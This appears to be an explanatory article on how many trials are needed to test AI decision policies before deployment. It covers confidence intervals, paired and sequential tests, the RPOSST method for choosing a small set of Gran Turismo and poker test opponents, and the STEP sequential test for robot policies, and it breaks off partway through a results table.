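# Test Budgets and Human Tester Time in Checking AI Decision Policies Before Deployment

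## How many trials a given certainty takes

An AI decision policy is a rule or trained model that chooses actions based on what it observes. Examples include a racing agent that reads the track and steers a car, and a language model that reads a customer's request and changes a booking. Developers test such policies before deployment, when other people start to depend on them, by running them many times in chosen situations and recording what happens. Every run uses machine time and money, and many also need a person to reset a robot, watch a car, grade an answer or play the customer. Developers cannot test a policy in every situation it will meet, so they have to decide whether to deploy it based on a limited number of runs.

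*Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as any mapping from observations to a distribution over actions, so the same policy may act differently on two occasions in the same situation. A test case is one specified situation, such as a weather setting, an opponent, a road scene or a customer request. A trial is one complete run of a policy in one test case. The test budget is the number of trials, money and human hours available.

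### What a test costs

If every policy runs in every test case the same number of times, the cost is a product:

cost = policies × test cases × repeats × (running cost + tester time)

Multiplying tester time by the tester's wage puts both terms in the bracket in dollars, so they can be added. If a developer runs five candidate policies three times each on forty test cases, the test has 600 trials. If each trial uses $2 of computing and 20 minutes of a tester who earns $30 an hour, it costs $12. The whole test then costs $7,200, of which $1,200 is for computing and $6,000 is for 200 hours of tester time.

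Long test cases raise both terms in the bracket, since the machine runs for longer and the tester has to watch for longer. Morrill and colleagues name both demands, and add that the total grows in proportion to the number of test cases. Longer cases also tend to need more repeats, because a long run contains more chance events and two runs of the same policy in the same case are more likely to end differently. If the record is only a pass or a fail, the tester learns no more from a long run than from a short one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes this complaint about tests of language models, which return a single bit after a great deal of work. If the product exceeds the budget, the developer has to cut one of its factors. Testing fewer policies may mean missing the best one, using fewer cases leaves situations untried, and running fewer repeats makes the results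 depend more on chance.

### Four purposes

The number of trials needed depends on what the tester wants to learn. The tester may want to estimate a success rate, compare two policies, find failures for engineers to fix, or show that some failure is rarer than a stated bound. The table gives one or two examples of each, at 95% confidence and 20 minutes of tester time per trial.

| Purpose | Example | Trials | Tester time |
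|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a success rate | 70%, to within 13 points | 50 | 17 hours |
| Estimate a success rate | 70%, to within 5 points | 323 | 108 hours |
| Compare two policies | tell 70% from 80% | 290 per policy | 193 hours |
| Find failures | see a 1-in-100 failure at least once | 299 | 100 hours |
| Bound a failure rate | show it is below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000, all clean | 10,000 hours |

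**Estimating a success rate.** Let p be the true share of trials that a policy would pass, and let n be the number of independent trials. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured share and the true one, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Miller (2024) recommends reporting the standard error next to every score in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide for people who test language models. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, and should contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. For 35 passes in 50 trials, the standard error is 6.5 points, so the interval runs from about 57% to 83%. That result is compatible with a policy that fails two times in five or one that fails one time in five. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the margin of about 13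 points takes four times as many trials. A margin of about 6 points takes 200 trials, and about 3 points takes 800.

The formula also gives intervals that are slightly too narrow in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true success rates and counted how often the intervals contained them. At 100 trials, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a policy passes every trial or none, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids this problem, or a simple Bayesian calculation. For 20 passes in 20 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 35 passes in 50, it runs from 56% to 81%, so the correction is small in the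 middle of the range.

**Comparing two policies.** A comparison needs more trials than an estimate, since both scores are uncertain. It also needs two tolerances: the false positive rate, which is how often the test declares a difference that does not exist, and the power, which is how often it detects a difference that does. With the conventional 5% and 80%, and with each policy running once in its own independent cases, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

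n per policy = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 70% and 80%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 trials per policy. For 70% and 75%, it gives about 1,250. A tester who runs only 50 trials of each policy will detect the ten-point difference about one time in five, so finding "no significant difference" in a test of that size is very weak evidence that the policies perform equally well.

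The easiest way to reduce the number of trials is to run both policies on the same test cases and analyse the difference in their scores case by case. Some cases are hard for any policy, and taking the difference removes much of the variation this causes. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models and found that the variance of this difference is usually about as large as the variance of one model's score. Independent cases would give twice that variance, so pairing cuts the 290 trials per policy to about 145.

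Comparing two systems can sometimes take far fewer trials than estimating their performance precisely. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed finished public tests of software agents (language models that act over many steps with tools) to find what share of the tasks would have supported the same verdicts on which of two agents scored higher. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, 15% of the tasks met the paper's targets for errors, coverage and unresolved pairs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, 90% were needed. Both figures are based on agreement with the full run, which has sampling error of its own.

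A tester looking for failures needs only an example to hand to an engineer, not a failure rate. If a failure occurs in a share f of trials, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 299 when f is 1 in 100. This assumes trials are spread evenly across cases, which a tester looking for failures has no reason to do. Suppose 99 of 100 test cases always succeed and one fails half the time. Running each case once has a 50% chance of showing the failure, but if the tester suspects the faulty case, running it alone five times has a 97% chance. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) draws the same distinction between spreading trials out to estimate an average and concentrating them to discover failures. The raw share of failures in a concentrated test no longer estimates the failure rate in use, unless the tester reweights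 the results.

**Showing that a failure is rare.** If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper bound on f, which is very close to 3/n when f is small. So 50 trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 6%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 20 minutes each, that is 10,000 tester hours, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person. If one trial fails, the same bound takes about 47,000 trials. This many trials is impractical for a physical robot that a person has to reset each time. Testers of self-driving cars do the same calculation in miles. The bound holds only for the mix of situations tested, so it does not apply if deployment brings a different mix.

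### New cases or repeated ones

The formulas so far treat n trials as n independent draws, but trials are often not independent. A tester limited to 400 trials can run 400 test cases once each or 10 cases 40 times each, and the two tests give very different amounts of evidence.

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts. The first comes from the choice of cases: a policy has a higher true success rate in some than in others. The second comes from chance within a case, where the same policy passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday. With n cases and K repeats of each,

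variance of the score = (between-case variance)/n + (within-case variance)/(nK)

Running each case more than once reduces only the within-case variance. Miller gives an example in which the true success rate varies evenly from 0 to 100% across cases, so the between-case variance is 1/12 and the within-case variance is 1/6. Running each case twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

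In that example, the total number of runs grows with K. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, hold the total fixed instead. The second term then stays constant however the runs are split, and only the number of cases matters, so each run should go to a new case until the cases run out. With 400 runs, and a between-case variance five times the within-case variance, they calculate that 100 cases run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 cases run 40 times each. None of their own measurements on language models reaches a ratio of five to one. On the hardest level of GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tools, about 70% of the variance in one model's results came from chance differences between runs of the same question. Even at that ratio, the larger set of cases cuts the standard error by about 61%, so the advice still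 holds. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives the same rule for programming agents, which is to run each new variant of a task once.

Counting repeats as new cases can make the standard error look much too small. Ten cases run 40 times each give 400 outcomes, and at a 70% success rate the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points. If each case always passes or always fails, the repeats add no information and the true standard error is 14.5 points. Miller warns against this pooling, but the first standard-error formula in Mustahsan and colleagues pools outcomes this way.

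Repeats do earn their cost in several situations. One is where a new case is expensive to make. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

best K = √((cost of making a case / cost of running it once) × (within-case variance / between-case variance))

If a case takes two hours to write and 20 minutes to run, and the variances are those of Miller's example, the best K is about 3.5 runs per case. If the cases already exist and take no time to set up, the formula gives a K below 1, so one run per case is best.

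Repeating cases is also the only way to add trials when there are no more cases to test, and the hardest level of GAIA has only 26 questions. If the tester cares only about those particular cases, the between-case term drops out, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are public.

Paired comparisons are the most common situation in which repeated runs on the same cases help. Subtracting one policy's results from the other's removes much of the variance between cases but none of the chance variation within them, so repeats can shrink most of what remains. Wang found this for most pairs of language models at the settings people normally use. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models scoring near 50%, with one run per problem, needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing with many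 repeats reduces it to between 2 and 4. New cases would still do better for the same money if the tester had them. In Miller's example with 198 paired questions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By his formula, spreading the same total number of runs over ten times as many questions would reduce it to 4.2.

Agents that carry out long tasks have a particular need for repeated trials. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 432 combinations of task and agent set-up, each run five times. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was run-to-run noise. After five runs, the confidence interval for a single combination was still wide.

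The number of repeats can vary by case. A case that always passes or always fails has no within-case variance, so running it a second time is wasted. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a classical rule, Neyman allocation, which assigns runs in proportion to each case's standard deviation. If half the cases have certain outcomes and the other half pass 50% of the time, this halves the variance due to repeats without adding runs. Because the tester does not know the standard deviations beforehand, the method uses part of the budget for a pilot round and allocates the remaining runs based on the results.

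New cases are worth less if they share an origin. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems from templates. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The textbook correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems per source and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same source. Here ρ was about 0.74, so using ten problems per template multiplies the variance by 7.7, and the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. On SWE-bench Verified, however, tasks from the same software project were only weakly correlated, and 40 tasks from two projects were worth about 26 tasks picked at random. The same issue arises with road scenes and customer requests,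 since ten variations on one road junction are worth less than ten different junctions.

Adding more cases of one kind also improves reliability only up to a limit. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves that no number of tasks can remove the variance from models ranking differently across benchmarks or scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). Under its assumptions, spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks raises reliability wherever the models' relative performance varies between benchmarks.

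### Looking before the end

All these numbers hold only if the tester fixes n in advance and looks at the result once. To save hours, a tester may instead check after every trial and stop as soon as one policy is significantly ahead. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller, 2010) warns people who compare versions of a web page against this habit, which statisticians call "repeated significance testing errors".

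When two policies are equally good, an ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty, provided the tester applies it only once. The measured gap between the policies grows and shrinks by chance as the trials come in. A tester who looks only at the end is misled only if the gap happens to be large then, but one who checks after every trial can stop as soon as a misleading gap appears, without running the later trials that might have closed it. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the problem formally as a sample size that is random and depends on the data. The ordinary calculation assumes a size chosen beforehand. If the trials could go on forever, a tester who kept checking with an ordinary test would be certain to find a significant difference eventually, even between identical policies. Readers of the final report usually cannot tell that the tester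 stopped early, because a significant result after 140 trials looks the same whether the tester planned 140 or stopped there.

Two simulations from outside AI show how much repeated testing can raise the false positive rate. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and applied an ordinary test every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. In about 35% of the simulations, the test had indicated an effect by the end. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a school experiment with 100 looks at the data and found a false positive rate of 37.6%, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the full sample size. Both rates are around seven times the error rate the tester assumed, though the rate varies with the number of looks and their spacing.

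A sequential test solves this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so the tester can stop at any time and the false positive rate stays within its limit. In both simulations, the sequential tests kept that rate below 5%, but they had less power. By the time each group in the school simulation had 200 pupils, they had detected a real effect in 17 to 21% of runs, while an ordinary test planned for that size would have detected it in 52%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* nonetheless calls it a myth that sequential methods are less effective than fixed ones. Both claims can hold because a sequential test is weaker at any one sample size but can stop early when the difference is large, which can lower the average number of trials. A tester who can decide in advance when to look, say after 100, 200 and 300 trials, can use a group-sequential design, which corrects only for those looks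 and loses less power.

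## Gran Turismo racing agents: replacing 46 test races with two

Stopping early saves trials within one comparison, but a developer with hundreds of policies and dozens of test cases also needs a way to run fewer cases. Sony's research company Sony AI faced this problem with Gran Turismo Sophy, a neural network that drives cars in the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo. The agent's limited-time release in Gran Turismo 7 began in February 2023. Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023), a blog post on its researchers' test method, reports that the company had hundreds of "good" policies and needed to pick one to race against hundreds of thousands of players.

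Training produces many candidate agents because developers save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals, and the last one is not reliably the best. In reinforcement learning, the network drives, receives rewards for progress and penalties for leaving the track or hitting other cars, and adjusts itself to earn more. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) tested checkpoints on slipstream passing, using the reduced air resistance behind a car to overtake it. Even with their best training settings, the success rate rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next.

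Any racing situation could be a test case, including an aggressive opponent, a timid one or a difficult first corner. The trials are also slow because the earlier game that Wurman and colleagues used ran only on PlayStations and only in real time. If a race lasts five minutes, running one candidate 20 times against each of 46 opponents takes about 77 hours on one console, and testing 300 candidates takes 23,000 hours. Some cases take longer or need a human quality tester for the whole race.

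For the earlier races against people, the developers relied heavily on human judgement. Before the first event, in July 2021, the agent raced top drivers and staff of the game's developer, Polyphony Digital, according to Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Gran Turismo Sophy*. Test drivers and stewards, the race referees, also judged how fairly it drove. When the researchers tried to penalise only the collisions that were the agent's fault, the stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive, so the researchers penalised every collision instead. Some of the testing was automatic, and one of the 21 consoles used to train policies for racing in traffic mainly evaluated intermediate policies. The agent's team lost in July by 86 points to 70 and, after changes to the agent's training, won in October by 104 to 52. Morrill and colleagues describe the skill tests of this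 period as hand-calibrated and set out to choose test cases automatically.

### How RPOSST chooses a test

The method, RPOSST (robust population optimization for a small set of test cases), starts from policies the developer already has, called tuning policies. The developer runs each one in every test case in the pool and records the average outcomes in a matrix A, where Aᵢⱼ is the result of policy j in case i. A policy's full score is the weighted average of its column. RPOSST searches for a small set of m cases, and weights for them, that give a score close to the full score. The developer then runs each new candidate in only those m cases.

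If w is the set of weights in the full test and ŵ the set in the small test, with zeros for the cases left out, the error for policy j is

error = |Σᵢ ŵᵢAᵢⱼ − Σᵢ wᵢAᵢⱼ|

Morrill and colleagues illustrate this on a conference poster with five policies and five test cases, which are races against opponents C1 to C5. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Each policy beats lower-numbered opponents, draws with the one that shares its number and loses to the rest. The table compares each policy's full score, which weights all five opponents equally, with its score on four smaller tests.

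| Policy | Full score | C5 only | C3 only | C2 and C4 | C1, C3 and C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.73 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.47 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.4 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.47 |
| 5 | +0.8 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.73 |
| Largest error | none | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

A developer who can run only one case would do better with C3 than with C5, the strongest opponent. C3 gives a maximum error of 0.6, while C5 gives an error of 1.4 for policy 4, which loses to C5 and scores −1 although its full score is +0.4. Using C2 and C4 with equal weights reduces the maximum error to 0.2, and using C1, C3 and C5 with weights of 0.27, 0.47 and 0.27 reduces it to 0.07.

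With so few policies and opponents, a person can find these tests by hand. The real problem is harder because the developer does not know which policies will need testing later, or which cases will matter most by then. Game designers might decide next year that leaving the track deserves a heavier penalty. RPOSST therefore treats test construction as a repeated game between a protagonist, who builds the test, and an antagonist, who looks for policies that the test scores badly. Each round has four steps:

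1. The protagonist chooses m test cases and their weights.
2. The algorithm samples N pairs, each made up of a tuning policy and a set of weights for the full test.
3. The antagonist keeps the k pairs with the largest errors.
4. The algorithm draws one of those k pairs at random, and its error is the protagonist's loss.

In the version that Morrill and colleagues recommend, the antagonist sees the chosen cases before acting. The algorithm tunes weights for every possible group of m cases in parallel and picks the best group at the end. All later candidates then take the same test, so their scores are comparable. An alternative draws a new group of cases for each test, which makes scores hard to compare.

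The weights come from an algorithm called regret matching⁺. For each case in a group, it keeps a running total of how much better the protagonist would have done by shifting weight towards that case. It resets negative totals to zero and makes the next round's weights proportional to the totals. Suppose the protagonist starts with C1, C3 and C5 at one third each. The largest error, 0.13, occurs for policy 1, which scores too high, and policy 5, which scores too low. Shifting weight from C1 to the other two cases corrects the first error, and shifting weight from C5 to the other two corrects the second. Both changes add weight to C3, so it ends up with 0.47, and the maximum error falls by half.

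The numbers k and N set how pessimistic the test is. If k equals N, the antagonist has no choice and the algorithm minimises the average error. If k is 1 and N is 100, it minimises something close to the worst-case error. The experiments used a version that fixes the ratio k/N at 1% and lets N grow without limit. This version lists every pair instead of sampling, and averages the error over the worst 1% by probability, a measure called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. In the Gran Turismo experiment, about 37 tuning policies and four sets of weights gave 148 equally likely pairs, so the worst 1% was the single worst pair and about half of the next. The poker experiments had fewer than 100 pairs, so the method minimised the worst error.

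### What the theorem guarantees

Morrill and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the test selected by the CVaR version. After T rounds, that error, averaged over the worst cases, exceeds the best possible m-case test's by at most an amount proportional to √(m/T), so running four times as many rounds halves the bound. The sampled version has a similar guarantee, but it holds only with a stated probability because this version has to estimate the errors and then use a further algorithm to pick the best group.

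This guarantee concerns only the optimisation, so the error may still be large if even the best test with two cases is poor. It applies to the tuning policies, and to a later candidate only if that candidate is a mixture of them. For example, if a candidate's results in every case are halfway between those of policies 2 and 4, its error cannot exceed the larger of their errors. The theorem does not limit the error for any other candidate.

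The method takes little computation if m is small. The Gran Turismo runs took about 90 seconds each on a 16-core machine. There are 1,035 ways to choose two opponents from 46, but about four billion ways to choose ten. For larger tests, the developer can add cases in stages, though the result may be less accurate.

### Results in racing and poker

The Gran Turismo 7 experiment used one-on-one races on a single track, Trial Mountain. The 46 policies were 43 checkpoints from one training run and three of the game's built-in drivers. Each policy was both a candidate and a possible opponent. Every pairing raced 20 times, with the two cars swapping starting sides for half the races. Morrill and colleagues then hid the results of a random 20% of the policies, built a two-opponent test from the rest, and measured its error on the hidden ones. They repeated this 100 times with different hidden sets.

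RPOSST chose opponents 16 and 41 in 90 of the 100 runs. Opponent 41 wins about half its races, so a race against it separates the stronger half of the candidates from the weaker half. Opponent 16 is weaker, but the worst candidates still lose to it. The best almost always beat it, which helps distinguish them from the merely good. Together, the two races identify policies 1, 29 and 43 as the strongest, the same three as the full test.

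This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the 46 policies were in the tuning set in any given run. It mainly shows that two rows summarise results the method had already used. Policy 1 is also a built-in driver in an overpowered car, so only two of the three policies were trained ones that a developer might deploy. Choosing the same pair each time also doesn't show that a test is accurate. A simpler method that accounted for uncertainty about the policies but not about the weights chose opponents 40 and 16 in 92% of runs.

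The errors on hidden policies are better evidence. On those policies, RPOSST roughly matched or beat the best simpler method, and its errors were noticeably lower on the policies that were hardest to score. Methods designed for the worst case generally beat the one that minimised the average error, and allowing for unknown policies usually helped more than allowing for unknown weights.

In a second analysis of the same races, Morrill and colleagues penalised collisions by giving both cars −1 if they touched. They left out the built-in drivers, which avoid contact so well that the rule would not have changed their results. All the methods had similar errors, which were higher than for win rates. Test drivers and stewards had objected to aggression in the earlier agents, so a developer choosing an agent to race the public would care about collisions, but races against two opponents measure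 these less accurately than speed.

The poker data covered 12 programs from the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition and 15 from the 2017 contest. Each pair of programs played the same hands from both seats, and the score was the number of chips won. On the 2017 data, RPOSST's errors on the hardest cases were substantially lower than the next best method's. Morrill and colleagues attribute this to its ability to weight the chosen opponents unequally, which the other methods mostly lacked. On the 2012 data, RPOSST was one of several methods with the lowest errors.

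They also invented a toy game, Racing Arrows, in which a slower leader tries to block a faster follower. Each player secretly picks an angle, and the follower is blocked if the two angles are close enough. Otherwise, the player who has travelled farther wins. Since races in this game take almost no computation, the researchers could create 500 policies for each role and hold out 96% of them, building the test from the remaining 20 tuning policies and 20 test cases. RPOSST was still almost always among the best methods. This setup is closer to how a developer would use RPOSST, building a test once from a few policies and reusing it for hundreds. But the 500 policies were spread evenly over the possible angles, so 20 drawn at random were likely to cover most of the range.

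### When the test pays for itself

A 46 × 46 matrix has 2,116 pairings, which is 42,320 races at 20 races per pairing. Each later candidate races two opponents instead of 46 and saves 44 pairings, so the matrix pays for itself after 2,116/44, or about 48 candidates. The general formula is

break-even = (tuning policies × test cases in the pool) / (test cases in the pool − m)

If m is much smaller than the pool, the break-even point is only slightly higher than the number of tuning policies. With 20 tuning policies instead of 46, the break-even point falls to about 21 candidates, though a smaller tuning set covers fewer kinds of behaviour.

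Sony AI reports a 23-fold reduction in testing, which is correct for each future candidate but leaves out the pairings needed to build the matrix. Testing 300 candidates against all 46 opponents takes 13,800 pairings. Building the matrix and then testing the candidates against two opponents takes 2,716, about a fifth as many.

A developer can break even sooner, because one result in a one-on-one race fills two cells of the matrix and a policy does not need to race itself. (Morrill and colleagues entered 50% for those self-pairings.) By using each race for both cells, the developer needs only 1,035 pairings and breaks even after about 24 candidates. If the tuning policies are candidates the developer would have tested in full anyway, the matrix requires no extra races and the saving starts with the next candidate.

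A developer whose test cases involve people, however, would have to start with a much smaller pool. If every race needed 20 minutes of a person's time, filling the matrix would take about 14,000 hours.

The small test also gives a noisier score. A full test has 920 races per candidate, so the standard error is about 1.6 points for a policy that wins half of them. Running 20 races against each of two opponents gives 40 races and, with equal weights, a standard error of up to 7.9 points. The standard error falls to about 5.6 points for a strong candidate that always beats opponent 16, because only the results against opponent 41 vary. Two candidates whose true scores differ by ten points could easily finish in the wrong order. The developer can reduce this noise by running more races against the two opponents, but the test then saves fewer races.

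### Candidates unlike the tuning policies

The experiments give little evidence of how the test would handle a new kind of policy. All 43 trained policies in Gran Turismo came from the same run, and 41 of them were saved at intervals of 75 epochs (an epoch is a fixed block of training). If the hidden checkpoint was from epoch 2,500, the tuning set usually contained a similar one from epoch 2,425 or 2,575. After a game's release, its developer may change the rewards, the network or the training opponents, and get policies with different faults. The poker programs are a better test of variety because they were competition entries, but there were at most 15 of them.

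In the five-policy example, the test with C2 and C4 is never wrong by more than 0.2 for the original policies, but the error can be much larger for a new one. Suppose a new policy beats C2 and C4 but loses to C1, C3 and C5. It scores +1 on the small test, level with policy 5, but its full score is −0.2, below policy 3. The error is 1.2, six times the previous maximum. On the three-case test, a policy that beats C1, C3 and C5 but loses to the other two has an error of 0.8, compared with 0.07 before.

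Less extreme faults can also go unnoticed. A policy that beats everyone except C1, perhaps because it runs into the back of slow cars, still gets a perfect score against C2 and C4. In the 46-opponent pool, a policy that beat only opponents 16 and 41 would have a perfect test score but a full win rate of about 4%. The two races predict the full win rate only to the extent that new policies resemble old ones.

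Morrill and colleagues advise developers to choose a varied tuning set, with weak and strong policies and some at the extremes of behaviour, trained in a similar way to the future candidates. In their example, one training run produces aggressive drivers and another polite ones, and the tuning set should include both. This helps with differences the developer can foresee. To catch others, the developer can occasionally run a candidate against the whole pool and rebuild the test if the two scores disagree. Doing this for one candidate in ten raises the average only from 2 pairings per candidate to 6.4, and the break-even point only from 48 candidates to about 53.

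### Exam questions and slot machines

Educational testers also have to choose a few questions from a large bank, and many of them use item response theory. This is a family of statistical models that estimate a student's chance of answering a question correctly from the student's unobserved skill. A common version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the student's skill, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates students just above that difficulty from those just below. The information a question gives about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the student has an even chance of answering correctly. The tester adds up the information from each question and chooses the set that gives the most at the skill levels of interest. Testers of language-model agents use related models to choose a subset of benchmark tasks.

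Opponent 41 is like a well-chosen exam question, since candidates beat it about half the time, and opponent 16 is like an easier one. Item response theory would also suit the five-policy example, because the policies can be ranked so that each beats every opponent below it. But this common model places all students on one scale of skill, and games often have cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which a single number for each policy cannot represent. RPOSST does not assume such a scale, but it needs a result for every tuning policy in every case, whereas an item response model can be fitted with gaps in the data.

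For comparison, Morrill and colleagues tested a greedy method modelled on the educational literature, rather than a full item response model. The greedy method adds one case at a time to minimise the maximum error. It was usually among the next best after RPOSST. In Gran Turismo it chose a different pair, opponents 39 and 32, in 87% of runs.

A developer can also save races when filling the matrix. Morrill and colleagues point to a 2019 method by Rowland and colleagues that treats each cell as an arm of a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of a gambler choosing which of several slot machines to play next. The algorithm can stop racing a pairing once its result is clear and spend the remaining races on closer ones. A checkpoint from epoch 5 probably does not need 20 races to show that it loses to one from epoch 4,000. This saves the most races when outcomes vary little, but each new policy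 adds a new set of arms that the algorithm has to estimate from scratch. A developer can use a bandit method to fill the matrix and then use RPOSST to reduce the number of races each later candidate needs. If the bandit method halved the number of races in the matrix, the break-even point would fall from 48 candidates to 24.

### Testing Gran Turismo agents since 2023

Agents and racing conditions have become more varied since the RPOSST experiment, which used one track. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that version 2.1 of Sophy races people in selected custom-race configurations. The agent in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) relies on vision, whereas the original Sophy received the positions and speeds of nearby cars directly from the game. A test tuned on the older kind of policy comes with no guarantee for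 the newer kind. The researchers evaluated each checkpoint of the vision-based agent over 500 four-lap races, in which it started at the back of a grid of 20 cars. The human expert and the champion they compared it with had three trials per scenario.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a study of learning rewards from human preferences, differs from RPOSST in using a small test to screen policies before a full one. Each Gran Turismo run lasted about 2,200 epochs and saved a checkpoint every five, for a total of about 440. The researchers considered it impractical to test every checkpoint on all 552 cars in the game, so they ran each one on a small subset of cars and discarded those that missed set thresholds. When they wanted an aggressive driver, for example, they dropped the slowest quarter and any policy with fewer than seven overtaking attempts. They then tested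 the remaining policies on all 552 cars and picked the best. The full test is likely to catch a policy that does well only on the subset, but a good policy that happens to do badly on the subset is discarded before the full test.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reduces tester time rather than the number of races. GPT-4.1, a language model that can interpret images, supplied the preferences used to choose between trained agents, and one author gave all the human feedback.

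## Comparing robot policies: when to stop testing

Racing-game policies can be tested on a console all night, but a person usually has to reset a robot's workspace after every trial, for example by unfolding a towel the robot has folded and laying it out again. Large policies also take time to compute each movement. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, report that researchers can therefore run only about 10 to 60 physical trials per setting. *PhAIL* (2026), a robot benchmark paper, surveys 13 papers on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Those papers typically report 10 to 20 trials for each model and task, and none reports a confidence interval. With 20 trials of each policy, an ordinary statistical test can tell a 50% success rate from a 70% one only about one time in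 four.

With an ordinary test, the tester must also choose the number of trials before knowing how large the gap between the policies is. If the gap is large, most of the trials are unnecessary. If it is small, the result is unclear, and the tester cannot add 20 more trials and test again without raising the false positive rate.

Snyder and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute and Princeton University designed a sequential test for this situation called STEP (Sequential Testing for Efficient Policy Comparison). The tester runs each policy once, then applies the test to the results to determine whether to stop or run another pair of trials. The researchers developed STEP for imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying human demonstrations, but it works for any policy whose trials end in a pass or a fail.

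### How STEP decides

The tester first chooses a false positive rate α, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials per policy, N. The state of the test consists of the baseline's successes, the new policy's successes and the number of trials each has had. The order of the successes doesn't matter. If the baseline has passed 4 of 10 trials and the new policy 9 of 10, the state is (4, 9, 10).

For each number of trials, STEP divides the possible states into three regions. In the first, the tester stops and concludes that the new policy is better; in the second, that the baseline is better. In the third, the tester runs another trial of each policy. If the state is still in the third region after N trials, the test ends without a decision.

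Larger stopping regions end the test sooner, but results from two equally good policies are then more likely to fall in one by chance. STEP limits this risk by spreading the error allowance α evenly over the N trials, so the total chance of a false positive by trial n is at most αn/N. With α at 5% and N at 50, the allowance is 0.5% after five trials and reaches the full 5% only after fifty.

Suppose both policies have a true pass rate of 50%. After five trials each, the chance that the new policy leads 5–0 is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%, so the tester can stop at that score. Scores of 5–1 and 4–0 each have a chance of about 0.5%. Stopping at any of the three scores would raise the total chance to 1.1%, above the 0.5% allowed by then.

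The tester does not know that the policies pass half the time, so the allowance has to hold whatever their success rate is. STEP checks about 100 possible values of a shared success rate p. It only needs to check equal policies because a new policy that is worse than the baseline is even less likely to build up a misleading lead. For each n, a computer then solves

maximise Σ w(x), subject to Σ Pₚ(x)w(x) ≤ αn/N for every p

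Here w(x) is the probability of stopping in state x, and Pₚ(x) is the chance that a test of two policies, both with success rate p, reaches x without stopping earlier. This is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The solution favours stopping in states that are rarely reached when the policies have equal success rates, because stopping there uses little of the allowance. In a borderline state, w(x) may be strictly between 0 and 1, and the tester then stops with that probability.

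The computer has to solve these problems in order, because the stopping regions at trial 10 affect which states the test can reach at trial 11. It can solve them all before the robot moves, so the tester then only has to look up each new score.

Snyder and colleagues spread the error allowance evenly, which they consider reasonable, and leave the search for a better spread to later work. Allowing more error early would speed up easy comparisons but leave less of the allowance for hard ones.

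### Towels, spills and carrots

Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with two other sequential tests. The first, which they call Lai after the statistician who developed it, assumes that measured success rates follow a normal distribution, which is accurate only in large samples. The second, SAVI (safe, anytime-valid inference), needs no maximum number of trials. In simulations with equally good policies, all three tests kept the false positive rate at or below 5%.

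The table shows how many trials per policy each test needed to reach a decision. The ranges come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 trials.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available | SAVI | Lai | STEP |
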